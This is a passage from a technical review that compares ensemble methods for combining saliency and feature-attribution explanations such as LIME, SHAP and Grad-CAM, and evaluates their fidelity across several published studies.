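Even the filtered votes trailed the best member in one ImageNet column, where lower is better. They kept 0.37 to 0.43 of predictions, against 0.34 for the best member. That 0.34 may be a misprint, because it is identical to the best member's masking score, while in every other ImageNet row the share of predictions kept is 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the masking score. As printed, it contradicts the paper's conclusion that filtered ensembles consistently improve on the best single explanation. The best member also led on one robustness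 measure for skin lesions, which tests how well the explanations hold up when salt-and-pepper noise is added to the picture.

A complementary score, computed by masking only the unimportant patches, barely differed between the explanations. On ImageNet, it was 0.62 for the best member and for all eight votes, and 0.61 for the average.

### The filter and its noise model

The filter comes from a theory of voting in which each method's ranking π is a noisy copy of one true ranking π*. The probability of seeing a particular ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the truth:

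P(π given π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*))

Here d is a distance between rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. For example, suppose d is the number of pairs in the wrong order, and γ is set so that each wrong pair halves a ranking's probability. With three features, a method then produces the true ranking 38% of the time, each of the two rankings with one wrong pair 19% of the time, each of the two with two wrong pairs 9.5%, and the reverse ranking 5%. If the methods also err independently, a suitable vote becomes more likely to recover the true ranking as more methods are added.

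The true ranking is unknown for a real network, so Xu and colleagues use the ensemble's ranking instead. They combine the top n methods by vote and, for every image, measure the distance between each method's ranking and the combined one. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether these distances follow the exponential pattern. The filter keeps the smallest n that passes the test.

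The check compares each method's ranking with the ensemble's own combined ranking, so it can't detect an error that the methods share. If several methods rank the same wrong patch first, their rankings will all be close to the combined ranking, just as they would be if they were all correct.

The filter looks for members that fit the noise model, but it draws them from the top of the list, so it also removes weak methods. The gain on ImageNet could come from either effect. A plain average of the same top n methods would help separate the two, but the reported results apply the filter only to votes. Without that comparison, the results are better evidence for choosing members carefully than for the noise model or for voting.

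Choosing the top methods also requires scoring all ten. If those scores come from the same pictures as the final test, both the filtered votes and the best single method have an advantage, because they were selected using the test data. A user who selects methods on one set of pictures and then explains different pictures could see smaller gains from either.

On independence, Xu and colleagues trained separate models on separate parts of the data and combined their explanations. The results were much the same as when all the models were trained on the same data. This suggests that sharing training data does little harm, but it doesn't show what happens when the explanation methods share a flaw, such as an unsuitable baseline value.

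### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

The earlier record starts more favourably. In 2019, Rieger and Hansen tested two ways of combining saliency maps, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Both first scale each method's map so that it sums to 1. AGG-Mean then takes the plain average of the J maps, and AGG-Var divides that average by a measure of disagreement:

AGG-Mean = (1/J) · Σ φⱼ

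AGG-Var = (1/J) · Σ φⱼ / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the methods' scores at a pixel, and ε is a constant that prevents division by a value near zero where the methods agree.

They scored the maps on five ImageNet networks with IROF, dividing each picture into 300 segments. Higher scores are better. LIME was compared with the two ensembles but was not part of either.

| Network | LIME | Best member | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
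|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 74.0 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 67.6 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 66.7 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 73.4 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 74.0 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

AGG-Mean beat the best member on four networks, by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and tied with it on ResNet50. Rieger and Hansen suggest that averaging helps most on complex networks, where the explanations are more uncertain. The results on the two ResNets are weak support for this, because AGG-Mean scored almost the same on both. It did no better than the best member on ResNet50 because guided backpropagation did unusually well there.

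AGG-Var improved on AGG-Mean by at most half a point. The two score similarly because the constant ε is large relative to σ. Rieger and Hansen tried three values and chose one ten times the average σ, so a pixel with average disagreement loses only about 9% of its score compared with a pixel on which all the methods agree. A pixel with twice the average disagreement loses 17%.

The case for averaging is stronger if you need one method for all five networks. The best single method is then Grad-CAM, with a mean score of 78.9, compared with 81.0 for AGG-Mean. Picking the best member separately for each network would give a mean of 79.7.

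Someone who now uses LIME would get most of the improvement by switching to a better single method. LIME averages 71.1 over the five networks. Switching to Grad-CAM alone would gain 7.8 points, and switching to AGG-Mean would gain 9.9, but both require access to the network's internals. LIME was the only method that failed to beat an edge detector on every network, although on Xception it scored higher than three of the five members.

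On simpler pictures, the ensembles' advantage over their best member was less consistent. Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of pixels from handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and correlated the drop in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Both ensembles did better than the single methods on clothing. On digits, AGG-Mean and guided backpropagation did best. Setting a pixel to black is a poor way to remove it from a black-and-white digit, so the clothing result is more informative.

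Ten people also marked the regions they considered important in 90 photographs. On ResNet101, AGG-Mean's maps had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with these regions, the same as SmoothGrad alone. Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two best members, raised it to 0.69. This similarity measures plausibility rather than fidelity, but a small ensemble of strong members again did better than a larger one.

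Averaging also made explanations harder to manipulate deliberately. An attacker who can alter a picture imperceptibly can make its explanation resemble that of a different picture. In tests on 100 pictures, such attacks raised the explanation's correlation with the attacker's target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for an average of three, even though the attacker knew which methods were in the average. An explanation that is harder to manipulate isn't necessarily more faithful on ordinary pictures, but the resistance may be useful in itself.

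### Insertion, deletion and more elaborate rules

Mahlau and Nolde (2022) averaged seven explanation methods, none of them LIME, on a ResNet18 and scored the result on 2,000 images. On ImageNet, the average had a better insertion score than any of the seven methods. Its deletion score was close to the best but worse than those of three methods: Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (a variant that uses many baselines) and iGOS++, which searches for a small mask that changes the prediction. All three scored much worse than the average on insertion.

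They conclude that the average is better overall than any member. That is reasonable for a user who values both tests, but a user who cares only about deletion would do better with one of those three methods. Part of the average's lead over iGOS++ may come from breaking ties among the pixels that iGOS++ scores as zero.

They then tried nine alternatives to the plain average. The table gives five of them, with results on ImageNet and on a dataset of German traffic signs:

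| Rule | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower is better) | Traffic signs, insertion | Traffic signs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| A version of AGG-Var | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
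| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.3827 | 0.0301 | 0.6312 | 0.0744 |
| Contextual improvement | 0.2646 | 0.0324 | 0.5908 | 0.0827 |

The best rule takes the methods' average score at each pixel and subtracts half their standard deviation, so a pixel ranks high only if most methods score it highly. It improved the insertion score by 2.3% on ImageNet and 0.9% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign result is the fairer estimate, because Mahlau and Nolde tuned every rule's settings on ImageNet and reused them unchanged on traffic signs.

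On the small model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, the same rule changes the average of LIME and occlusion from (4, 1.5, 1.5) to (4, 1.25, 1.25). This lowers the infidelity from 0.375 to 0.344, but only because LIME happens to have both lower scores and lower infidelity. If the method with higher scores were more accurate, subtracting the standard deviation would move the average away from it.

More complicated rules did no better. The restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a common pattern from the members' maps, slightly improved insertion on ImageNet but fell well behind the plain average on traffic signs. Contextual improvement, a formula from the theory of efficient search, did worst of all because it highlights only a few pixels, while insertion and deletion depend on the order of every pixel.

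The number of methods in the ensemble also mattered. Mahlau and Nolde started with the best method and added the others from strongest to weakest. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the deletion score was best with only two methods. The losses were small, but they support the suspicion that much of the benefit of Xu and colleagues' filter comes from leaving out weak methods.

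### Twelve methods, including LIME

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues (2024) included LIME as one of twelve members in *NormEnsembleXAI*. They used 500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes and set aside a fifth of them for testing. With suitable normalisation, the averaged explanation scored 0.023 on pixel flipping (lower is better), compared with a mean of 0.051 for its members.

That comparison leaves out the best single method. According to the paper's text, at least one single method did better than the ensembles in every category of test, including faithfulness, but the best method changed from one category to another. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues therefore recommend ensembles for performing reasonably well in every category, which is a weaker claim than saying they have higher fidelity.

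They also tried taking the highest or lowest of the members' scores at each pixel. With the two better normalisations, the maximum scored 0.022, about the same as averaging. The minimum scored 0.058 to 0.078 across all three normalisations, worse than the single methods scored on average.

Taking the minimum does badly because one method's low score for a feature can override high scores from all the others. On the small model, LIME scores the features (4, 1, 1), occlusion (4, 2, 2) and the bad method (0, 3, 3), so the minimums are (0, 1, 1). This ranks the most important feature last and raises the deletion area to 3.67, compared with 1.67 for the plain average of the three methods.

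Pixel flipping did not distinguish the maximum from the average, but a test that compares the explanation of the predicted class with that of a randomly chosen class did. A low score means that the two explanations differ, as they should if the explanation is specific to the prediction. With the same normalisation, the average scored 0.107 and the maximum 0.590. The mean score for a single method was 0.367, so on this test the maximum was worse than picking a method at random.

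### Votes on tabular data

Users are most likely to combine LIME with SHAP on tabular data, and two studies have tried votes there. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, combined LIME with Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and two methods that score features for a whole dataset. They made four artificial datasets with 20 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the answer. They trained five kinds of model on each dataset and checked whether the relevant features ranked highest.

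The plain average found nearly all of them. Sorting by average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count, succeeded in only 2 of 20 tests. Counting how many methods put each feature in their top few did better than average rank but worse than the plain average. Banegas-Luna and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ties. Some methods give zero to most features, so their order is arbitrary, but ranking the features uses that order as if it were meaningful.

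Voting also discards the sizes of the scores, and if three features matter and 72 don't, those sizes separate the two groups. The harmonic and geometric means did even worse, because neither works properly with zero or negative scores.

The plain average's success is harder to interpret. The researchers averaged the scores without first putting them on a common scale, so the methods with the largest scores dominated. A single method might have done just as well, but the study compares the ensembles only with one another.

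Their own rule, which did best, scales the scores from 0 to 1 and weights them by the model's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. The accuracy weight multiplies all the scores for a model by the same number, so it can't change which features rank highest for that model. The gain must come from the scaling or the confidence weights.

The target is also the rule that generated the data, which may differ from what a model learned. On one dataset, the nearest-neighbour model explained only about half of the variation in the answers, yet the new rule still found all four relevant features. If the model made poor use of one of them, a faithful explanation would have ranked that feature low.

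*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) compares a vote with the individual methods it combines. It uses LIME, SHAP and Anchor to explain random forests on three credit datasets, one on breast cancer and one on student depression. A feature scores 1 for first place in a method's ranking, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third. Each method's vote is also weighted by its faithfulness, stability and simplicity on the prediction being explained. When the weights are equal, one first place counts for more than three second places.

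Their faithfulness score is the correlation, across features, between 1/(the feature's rank) and the change in output when only that feature is set to a baseline value. For each prediction, they ranked the ensemble and its three members from 1 (best) to 4, then averaged each method's ranks across predictions. They tested two ways of setting the weights on five datasets, which gives ten comparisons.

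The ensemble ranked ahead of its best member in two comparisons, level with it in two and behind it in six. It ranked ahead of LIME in eight. Across all ten, the mean rank was 2.19 for SHAP, 2.40 for the ensemble, 2.63 for Anchor and 2.78 for LIME. SHAP alone was therefore the better choice on this test, even though the ensemble's voting weights took its members' faithfulness into account.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested only about ten predictions per dataset, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant. Their main aim was an explanation that didn't come last on any of the three criteria, which is a lower standard than beating the best member. The ensemble usually met that standard.

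They tested a second voting rule, Condorcet, which ranks each pair of features by majority vote, on five predictions per dataset. They conclude that the weighted sum of votes is more effective. But on faithfulness alone, the weighted sum gave the ensemble a better average rank than Condorcet did on the three credit datasets and a worse one on the two health datasets.

### The studies side by side

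| Study | Members | LIME a member? | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Hansen, 2019 | 5 | No | IROF on five networks | Best member | Average ahead on four, tied on one |
| Mahlau and Nolde, 2022 | 7 | No | Insertion and deletion | Every member | Average ahead on insertion, behind three members on deletion |
| Banegas-Luna and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | Yes | Finding known features | Other combinations only | Average ahead of votes |
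| Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues, 2024 | 12 | Yes | Pixel flipping | Mean member, and best member in the text | Average well ahead of the mean member, behind the best |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | Yes | Removing one feature at a time | Best member | Vote ahead in two comparisons, tied in two, behind in six |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | No | Masking 20 patches | Best member | Average behind, filtered votes ahead |

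The ensembles that most clearly beat their best member all exclude LIME. LIME's absence may not be the reason, because the studies also differ in their data, tests and other members. Adding LIME to AGG-Mean in Rieger and Hansen's set-up and scoring the five networks again would test its effect directly. LIME scored 1 to 14 points below the best member there, so it would have to make quite different mistakes from the other methods to improve the ensemble.

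## Does fitting the weights to a fidelity score help?

A plain average gives a weak method the same weight as a strong one, so adding methods can make the ensemble worse. Decker and colleagues instead set the weights based on each method's errors on the prediction being explained. Their ensembles consistently beat the best individual method on the score used for fitting, but less consistently on other scores.

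### Fitting the weights for one prediction

Decker and colleagues start with the maps that several methods produce for one picture. They take the absolute value of every score and divide each map by its largest value, so all scores lie between 0 and 1. They make 50 copies of the picture, blurring a different random 20% of it each time, and run the network on each copy. As in any infidelity test, they compare the actual change in output with the change that each method predicts. The result is a table of errors with one row per copy and one column per method.

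Because the weights add up to 1, the ensemble's error in any row is the weighted sum of the members' errors in that row. Its infidelity is therefore

infidelity(w) = wᵀ·M·w

Here w is the list of weights, and M holds the average product of the errors for every pair of methods. The diagonal entries of M are the methods' own infidelities, and the other entries measure how far two methods make the same mistakes. Minimising this expression with non-negative weights that add up to 1 is a convex quadratic program, so a standard solver finds the overall minimum.

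On the small model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, LIME and occlusion never err on the same removal, so the off-diagonal entries of M are zero. The diagonal entries are 0.5 for LIME and 1.0 for occlusion. If LIME has weight a and occlusion has weight b, the infidelity is 0.5a² + b². The mixture that minimises it is the same as before, two parts LIME to one part occlusion.

Fitting the weights is a regression, much like LIME's, but it estimates one weight per method instead of one coefficient per superpixel, so it may need far fewer altered copies.

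Unlike equal weights, the ideal fitted weights can't do worse than the best member on a given prediction and test, because fitting can put all the weight on one method. Weights estimated from a sample can do worse, though. Suppose the sample for the small model contains only the removals of feature 1, feature 2, feature 3, and features 1 and 2 together. Occlusion predicts all four exactly, so it gets all the weight, but its infidelity over all eight removals is 1.0, twice LIME's.

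### What the generalisation bound promises

Decker and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a small sample. With m altered copies and k methods, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

infidelity with fitted weights − infidelity with ideal weights ≤ C·√(4·ln(16k/δ)/m)

C is a constant that depends on how large the errors can get. Quadrupling m halves the bound. The number of methods has little effect on the bound, which rises by about 4% when going from seven methods to fourteen if δ is 0.05.

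At the sample size in their experiments, the bound gives no practical assurance. With 50 copies, seven methods and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.79. By their formula, C is at least five times the largest squared error that any member can make. The bound therefore allows an excess of at least 3.9 times that error, but no weighted average of the members can have an infidelity above the largest squared error. The bound would need more than 770 copies to exclude anything, so the evidence that 50 are enough has to come from experiments.

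### Results on five networks

Decker and colleagues fitted the weights on 50 altered copies and scored the result on 200 new ones. They used 500 ImageNet pictures and combined seven explanation methods, including SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients but not LIME. Of the five models tested, DeiT and SwinT are transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches, and the other three are convolutional networks.

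| Network | Best member | Plain average | Fitted ensemble | Reduction from best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 | 8% |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 | 11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 | 7% |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 | 13% |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 | 9% |

The fitted ensemble beat the best member on all five networks, and the plain average lost to it on all five, though by very little on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. Decker and colleagues found the same pattern with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, where the fitted ensemble's infidelity was 6% to 12% below the best member's. Most studies of averaging either don't compare the ensemble with its best member or find that it does no better.

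The fitted ensemble also had the highest faithfulness correlation on all five networks. The lead was small on MobileNetV2 (0.325 against 0.319 for Grad-CAM) and larger on DeiT (0.372 against 0.311). This test is not an independent check, because it blurs the same kind of region as the infidelity test.

Decker and colleagues don't report how well the ensemble compares with picking the member that has the lowest error on each picture. A user could do this with the same 50 tests of every member on each picture that set the ensemble's weights. The "best member" in the table is one method used for all 500 pictures, so we can't tell how much of the 7% to 13% comes from mixing methods and how much from choosing between them.

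In a smaller test on 100 pictures, the fitted ensemble had an infidelity of 2.69 with two methods. Adding guided backpropagation lowered it to 2.46, and adding four more methods lowered it only to 2.43. The extra methods did no harm, because fitting can give a useless method a weight of zero. It can do this separately for each picture, whereas Xu and colleagues filter out weak methods before voting.

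One further test, also on 100 pictures with a ResNet18, included LIME. An ensemble of LIME, Shapley values and feature ablation had an infidelity of 2.92, an ensemble of three gradient methods had 2.82, and an ensemble of all six had 2.76. Adding the three perturbation methods to the gradient ensemble therefore lowered infidelity by about 2%. The six methods' individual scores aren't reported, and the test doesn't isolate LIME's contribution.

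### Other fidelity tests

Decker and colleagues also fitted weights for robustness. They added slight noise to the picture, explained it again and measured how much the map changed, then chose the weights that kept this change small. For a third ensemble, they put infidelity and this robustness score on a common scale and chose the weights that minimised their sum.

They scored all three on tests that played no part in the fitting, using a ResNet18 and seven gradient methods. Two tests measure infidelity with a different fill in place of the blur. The third is ROAD, which removes the top-ranked pixels and fills the gaps from their neighbours. It reports the change in the network's confidence in the correct class, so a more negative number is better. Lower is better in every row:

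| Test | Best member | Plain average | Fitted to infidelity | Fitted to robustness | Fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, filled with zeros | 3.14 | 3.16 | 2.82 | 2.97 | 2.83 |
| Infidelity, filled with the picture's mean | 3.10 | 3.23 | 2.78 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| ROAD, 10% removed | −3.09 | −2.21 | −2.66 | −3.36 | −3.30 |
| ROAD, 30% removed | −6.79 | −5.68 | −6.12 | −7.17 | −7.14 |
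| ROAD, average of nine levels | −9.84 | −9.57 | −9.50 | −10.37 | −10.25 |

Infidelity still improved with a different fill, so the improvement isn't specific to blurring. It did not extend to ROAD. At 10% removal, the ensemble fitted to infidelity scored −2.66, worse than guided backpropagation alone at −3.09. Across removal levels from 10% to 90%, the ensemble's mean score was also slightly worse than that of the plain average, which overtook it once half of the pixels were removed.

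Infidelity depends on the sizes of the scores and ROAD only on their order, so weights that suit one needn't suit the other. More surprisingly, the ensemble fitted to robustness did best on ROAD, although its weights contain no information about how the network responds to removed pixels. The choice of members may explain this. On the same network, guided backpropagation and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added, were the two most stable of the seven methods and also the two best on ROAD. An optimiser that selects for stability would therefore tend to choose methods that also do well on ROAD.

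That coincidence may not hold for other members. With the seven methods in the five-network experiment, the ensemble fitted to robustness had higher infidelity than the best member on four networks and was nearly equal to it on SwinT. Stability is also a risky target because a map that never changes is perfectly stable but doesn't describe the network. Guided backpropagation, for example, produced much the same map after Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

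Decker and colleagues stress that on each of these tests, one of their three ensembles came first. But three ensembles have more chances to come first than one, and a user has to choose a target before seeing the results. Their recommended default, the ensemble fitted to both, also does well when judged alone. It beat the best member in every row of the table and had lower infidelity than the best member on all five networks. On the four additional datasets, it beat the best member on two and fell just short of it on the other two.

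### Is it circular to fit and judge on the same score?

An ensemble that minimises infidelity will naturally do well on it, so Decker and colleagues test theirs on 200 alterations that the optimiser never used. This shows that the weights did not merely memorise 50 random regions. But the new alterations come from the same picture and hide pixels in the same way. If blurring a region makes the network behave unnaturally, it does so in both samples, and the weights will fit that behaviour too.

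Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show that direct optimisation can go badly wrong. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), works on one image at a time. It adjusts five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to keep the network's output for the chosen class as high as possible, then averages the masks into a single map. Despite its name, EQO doesn't combine explanation methods.

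On ImageNet, EQO's insertion score was 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best standard methods. But its deletion scores were the worst in the comparison, and its maps were scattered fragments. Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, one after another, until the class probability halved, and repeated the insertion test. EQO kept 79% of its score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the other methods they list kept 36% to 46%. This suggests that the pixels EQO selected produced the right class largely through channels the original prediction hadn't depended on.

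In a further check, the optimiser started from an all-black picture, which has no content to explain, and still got convolutional networks to predict the requested class in 93% to 100% of attempts. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that switching off channels can itself put a network in an unnatural state, but the black pictures are independent evidence of the same problem.

Optimising a fidelity score doesn't always have this result. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. They trained it on 10,000 pictures and tested it on 1,000 others, so unlike EQO, it never optimised a map for the picture being tested. Ra-NEM had the best insertion-minus-deletion score on three of four image networks, but on the fourth, VGG16, it ranked fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

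Ra-NEM also did well on a test outside its training objective, which measures how much of a picture must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, the class changed after removing 17% of the picture using Ra-NEM's ranking, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM kept its lead on another network when the removed parts were filled with zeros, blur or random noise. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because Ra-NEM was trained with all three fills.

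Ra-NEM's training included deletion as well as insertion, which may have prevented the shortcut found with EQO. Møller and colleagues didn't run Zhang and McMillan's channel test, so this is a guess.

A weighted ensemble has much less freedom than either method. It has only seven non-negative weights, so it can't create a pattern of pixels from scratch, and each pixel's score stays between its lowest and highest scores from the member methods. EQO's extreme failure is therefore unlikely. The milder failure, in which a gain on the chosen score disappears on another, did happen on ROAD.

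Refitting the weights for each picture avoids the losses that Mahlau and Nolde saw when they reused some of their ImageNet settings on traffic signs, but it adds a fitting step for every prediction.

### Weights from several criteria

Chatterjee and colleagues set the weights of LIME, SHAP and Anchor using scores for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. To measure stability, they refit each explanation method on a noisy version of the training data and check whether the feature ranking changes. They add noise by swapping some values with those of similar records, which they find using an autoencoder, a network that compresses data. This keeps categories such as occupation valid, which random numerical noise would not.

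They turn the three scores into a weight with TOPSIS, a method from decision-making research. TOPSIS treats each explanation method as a point with one coordinate per criterion. It then imagines an ideal method, with the best observed value on every criterion, and a worst one. The weight is

weight = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to ideal)

Scores range from 0 for a method that is worst on everything to 1 for one that is best on everything. They also try EDAS, which measures distances from the average method instead.

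The three criteria count equally, so high stability can offset poor fidelity. Suppose method A scores 0.8 on faithfulness and 0.4 on stability, method B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and they are equally simple. TOPSIS gives both a weight of 0.5, although B's faithfulness score is half of A's. The weights also don't account for whether methods make the same mistakes. Two near-copies of a good method would each get a high weight and together outweigh a third method. The matrix M in Decker and colleagues' approach records this overlap.

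The table averages the methods' ranks over five tabular datasets and both weighting schemes, with 1 the best and 4 the worst:

| Method | Simplicity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.53 | 2.65 | 2.40 |
| SHAP | 3.26 | 1.02 | 2.19 |
| Anchor | 1.71 | 3.86 | 2.63 |
| LIME | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.78 |

The ensemble leads only on simplicity, a score on which the methods can differ only through ties in their rankings. The score depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the features' ranks and on how spread out the ranks are. Without ties, the ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and so on in some order, so both quantities are the same for every ranking of a given dataset's features.

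Circularity is a more serious concern here than in Decker and colleagues' work. This study uses the same scores to set the weights and to evaluate the ensemble, on the same predictions and with no fresh samples. Even with this advantage, the ensemble did not beat SHAP on faithfulness. On PAKDD2010, one of the credit datasets, it tied with Anchor for last place on faithfulness under TOPSIS and came last outright under EDAS. With so few predictions, however, these differences could easily be due to chance.

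### Weights from robustness

AGREE also weights methods by a property other than fidelity. The original version, in *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023), measured how much methods agree across the neighbourhood of similar inputs. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, a summary of Pirie's doctoral research, describes a revised version that replaces agreement with robustness, because agreement reflected an explanation's quality only indirectly.

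AGREE measures robustness by altering the input in steps towards another real example of the same class that is close to the boundary with a different class. At each step, it records how similar the altered input is to the original and how similar their explanations are. Plotted over the steps, these two similarities form curves that stay close together if the explanation method is robust. The method's weight depends on the area between the curves and on how similar their shapes are. In a test on 50 inputs, this approach gave more realistic alterations than random noise did.

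Pirie then compared four ways of combining explanations on infidelity: the robustness-weighted average, the plain average, the median, and the single most robust explanation. The two averages did best. According to the summary, which gives no figures, they performed similarly when the robustness scores were equal, but this is inevitable because equal scores give equal weights. The test therefore gives little reason to compute the weights, though it does suggest that choosing the most robust method is a poor way to find the most faithful one.

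Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested a similar scheme, applying Bobek and colleagues' weighting to twelve methods, including LIME, with weights from stability and from consistency between models. The weighted ensemble scored 0.024 on pixel flipping, where lower is better, against 0.023 for a plain average of normalised scores. It took 49 seconds to compute per explanation, compared with about a tenth of a second for the plain average.

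### Training on human-drawn masks

A supervised ensemble learns from outlines that people drew. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues tested one, SupervisedXAI, which Zou and colleagues designed to locate lung damage from Covid-19. It joins all the members' maps for a picture into one list of numbers and trains a kernel ridge regression, a flexible regression method, to predict the object's outline from that list. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also tried a version that gives small objects more weight in training.

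They measured localisation with the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline. The first row of the table is the average of the twelve individual methods, not the best of them:

| Explanation | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Similarity to another class's map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single method | 0.051 | 0.72 | 0.367 |
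| Trained on masks | 0.104 | 0.76 | 0.757 |
| Trained on masks, small objects weighted | 0.102 | 0.81 | 0.735 |
| Plain average, z-scores | 0.023 | 0.79 | 0.107 |

Training on the masks raised localisation from 0.72 to as much as 0.81, but pixel flipping worsened from 0.051 to about 0.10, so the maps became more plausible but less faithful. The last column suggests that this happened because the ensemble learned to outline objects, since it gave similar maps whichever class it was explaining. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also noticed that its scores were highest in the middle of the picture and close to zero near the edges, which fits where photographers usually put objects but gives no information about the network.

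Even the gain in plausibility may have little to do with the masks. The plain average reached 0.79 without any, and the test set had only 100 pictures, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is about two pictures. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues describe the localisation of all the ensembles as statistically the same.

### Cost and shared weaknesses

Once the members' maps exist, fitting weights to infidelity takes only 51 runs of the network, one for the original picture and 50 for the altered copies. Decker and colleagues timed it at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds per picture on six networks, with seven members.

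Fitting to robustness is much slower because every member has to explain all 50 noisy copies. With seven members, that means 350 extra explanations, and it took 7.5 to 37 seconds. The ensemble fitted to both scores, which Decker and colleagues recommend as the default, took up to 39 seconds. Those times are for methods that need few runs of the network. Including LIME with 1,000 masks would add 50,000 runs to explain the noisy copies. Decker and colleagues consider the extra computation minor when the decision being explained is critical.

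More computation doesn't remove the shared weaknesses that Decker and colleagues warn about, and they introduce another by taking the absolute values of the scores, which erases the difference between a feature that raises the output and one that lowers it. For the model 3·z1 − 3·z2 with both features present, the correct scores are 3 and −3, and removing both features leaves the output unchanged. Taking absolute values makes both scores 3, which implies that removing both features would lower the output by 6. Even if every member's original scores are correct, every weighted average of their absolute values has this error. The infidelities in the five-network table are therefore for unsigned versions of the methods, and Integrated Gradients with its signs intact could score quite differently.

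## What does agreement between methods show?

Users often run several explanation methods on one prediction and trust the result more when the methods agree. But two methods can agree because both describe the model correctly or because both make the same assumptions. They can disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different things, and averaging their results doesn't distinguish these cases.

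### How researchers measure disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists when they would say that two explanations disagree. Twenty-one said when the top features differ, 19 when features have opposite signs, and 18 when the top features are in a different order. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one said that the sizes of the scores can't be compared across methods.

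The six measures developed from these interviews therefore use the sizes of the scores only to rank features. The last column below shows their values for two explanations of the same prediction, (5, 3, −2, 1) and (4, −2, −3, 1), using the top three features where a measure needs a cut-off.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
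| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

Two explanations can agree perfectly by one measure and on only a third of the features by another. The measures also differ in how much agreement they show by chance. On average, two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five and put half of all pairs in the same order, but have a rank correlation of zero.

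Measuring the distance between feature scores can hide changes that users would notice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated SHAP explanations of the same prediction and finds that the distance between them can be small even when the top features change. When two features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can reverse their ranking.

### How often methods disagree

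Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, though chance alone would give about 0.02.

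On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 across superpixels, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the image parts affects agreement. But the two results also come from different pairs of methods, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

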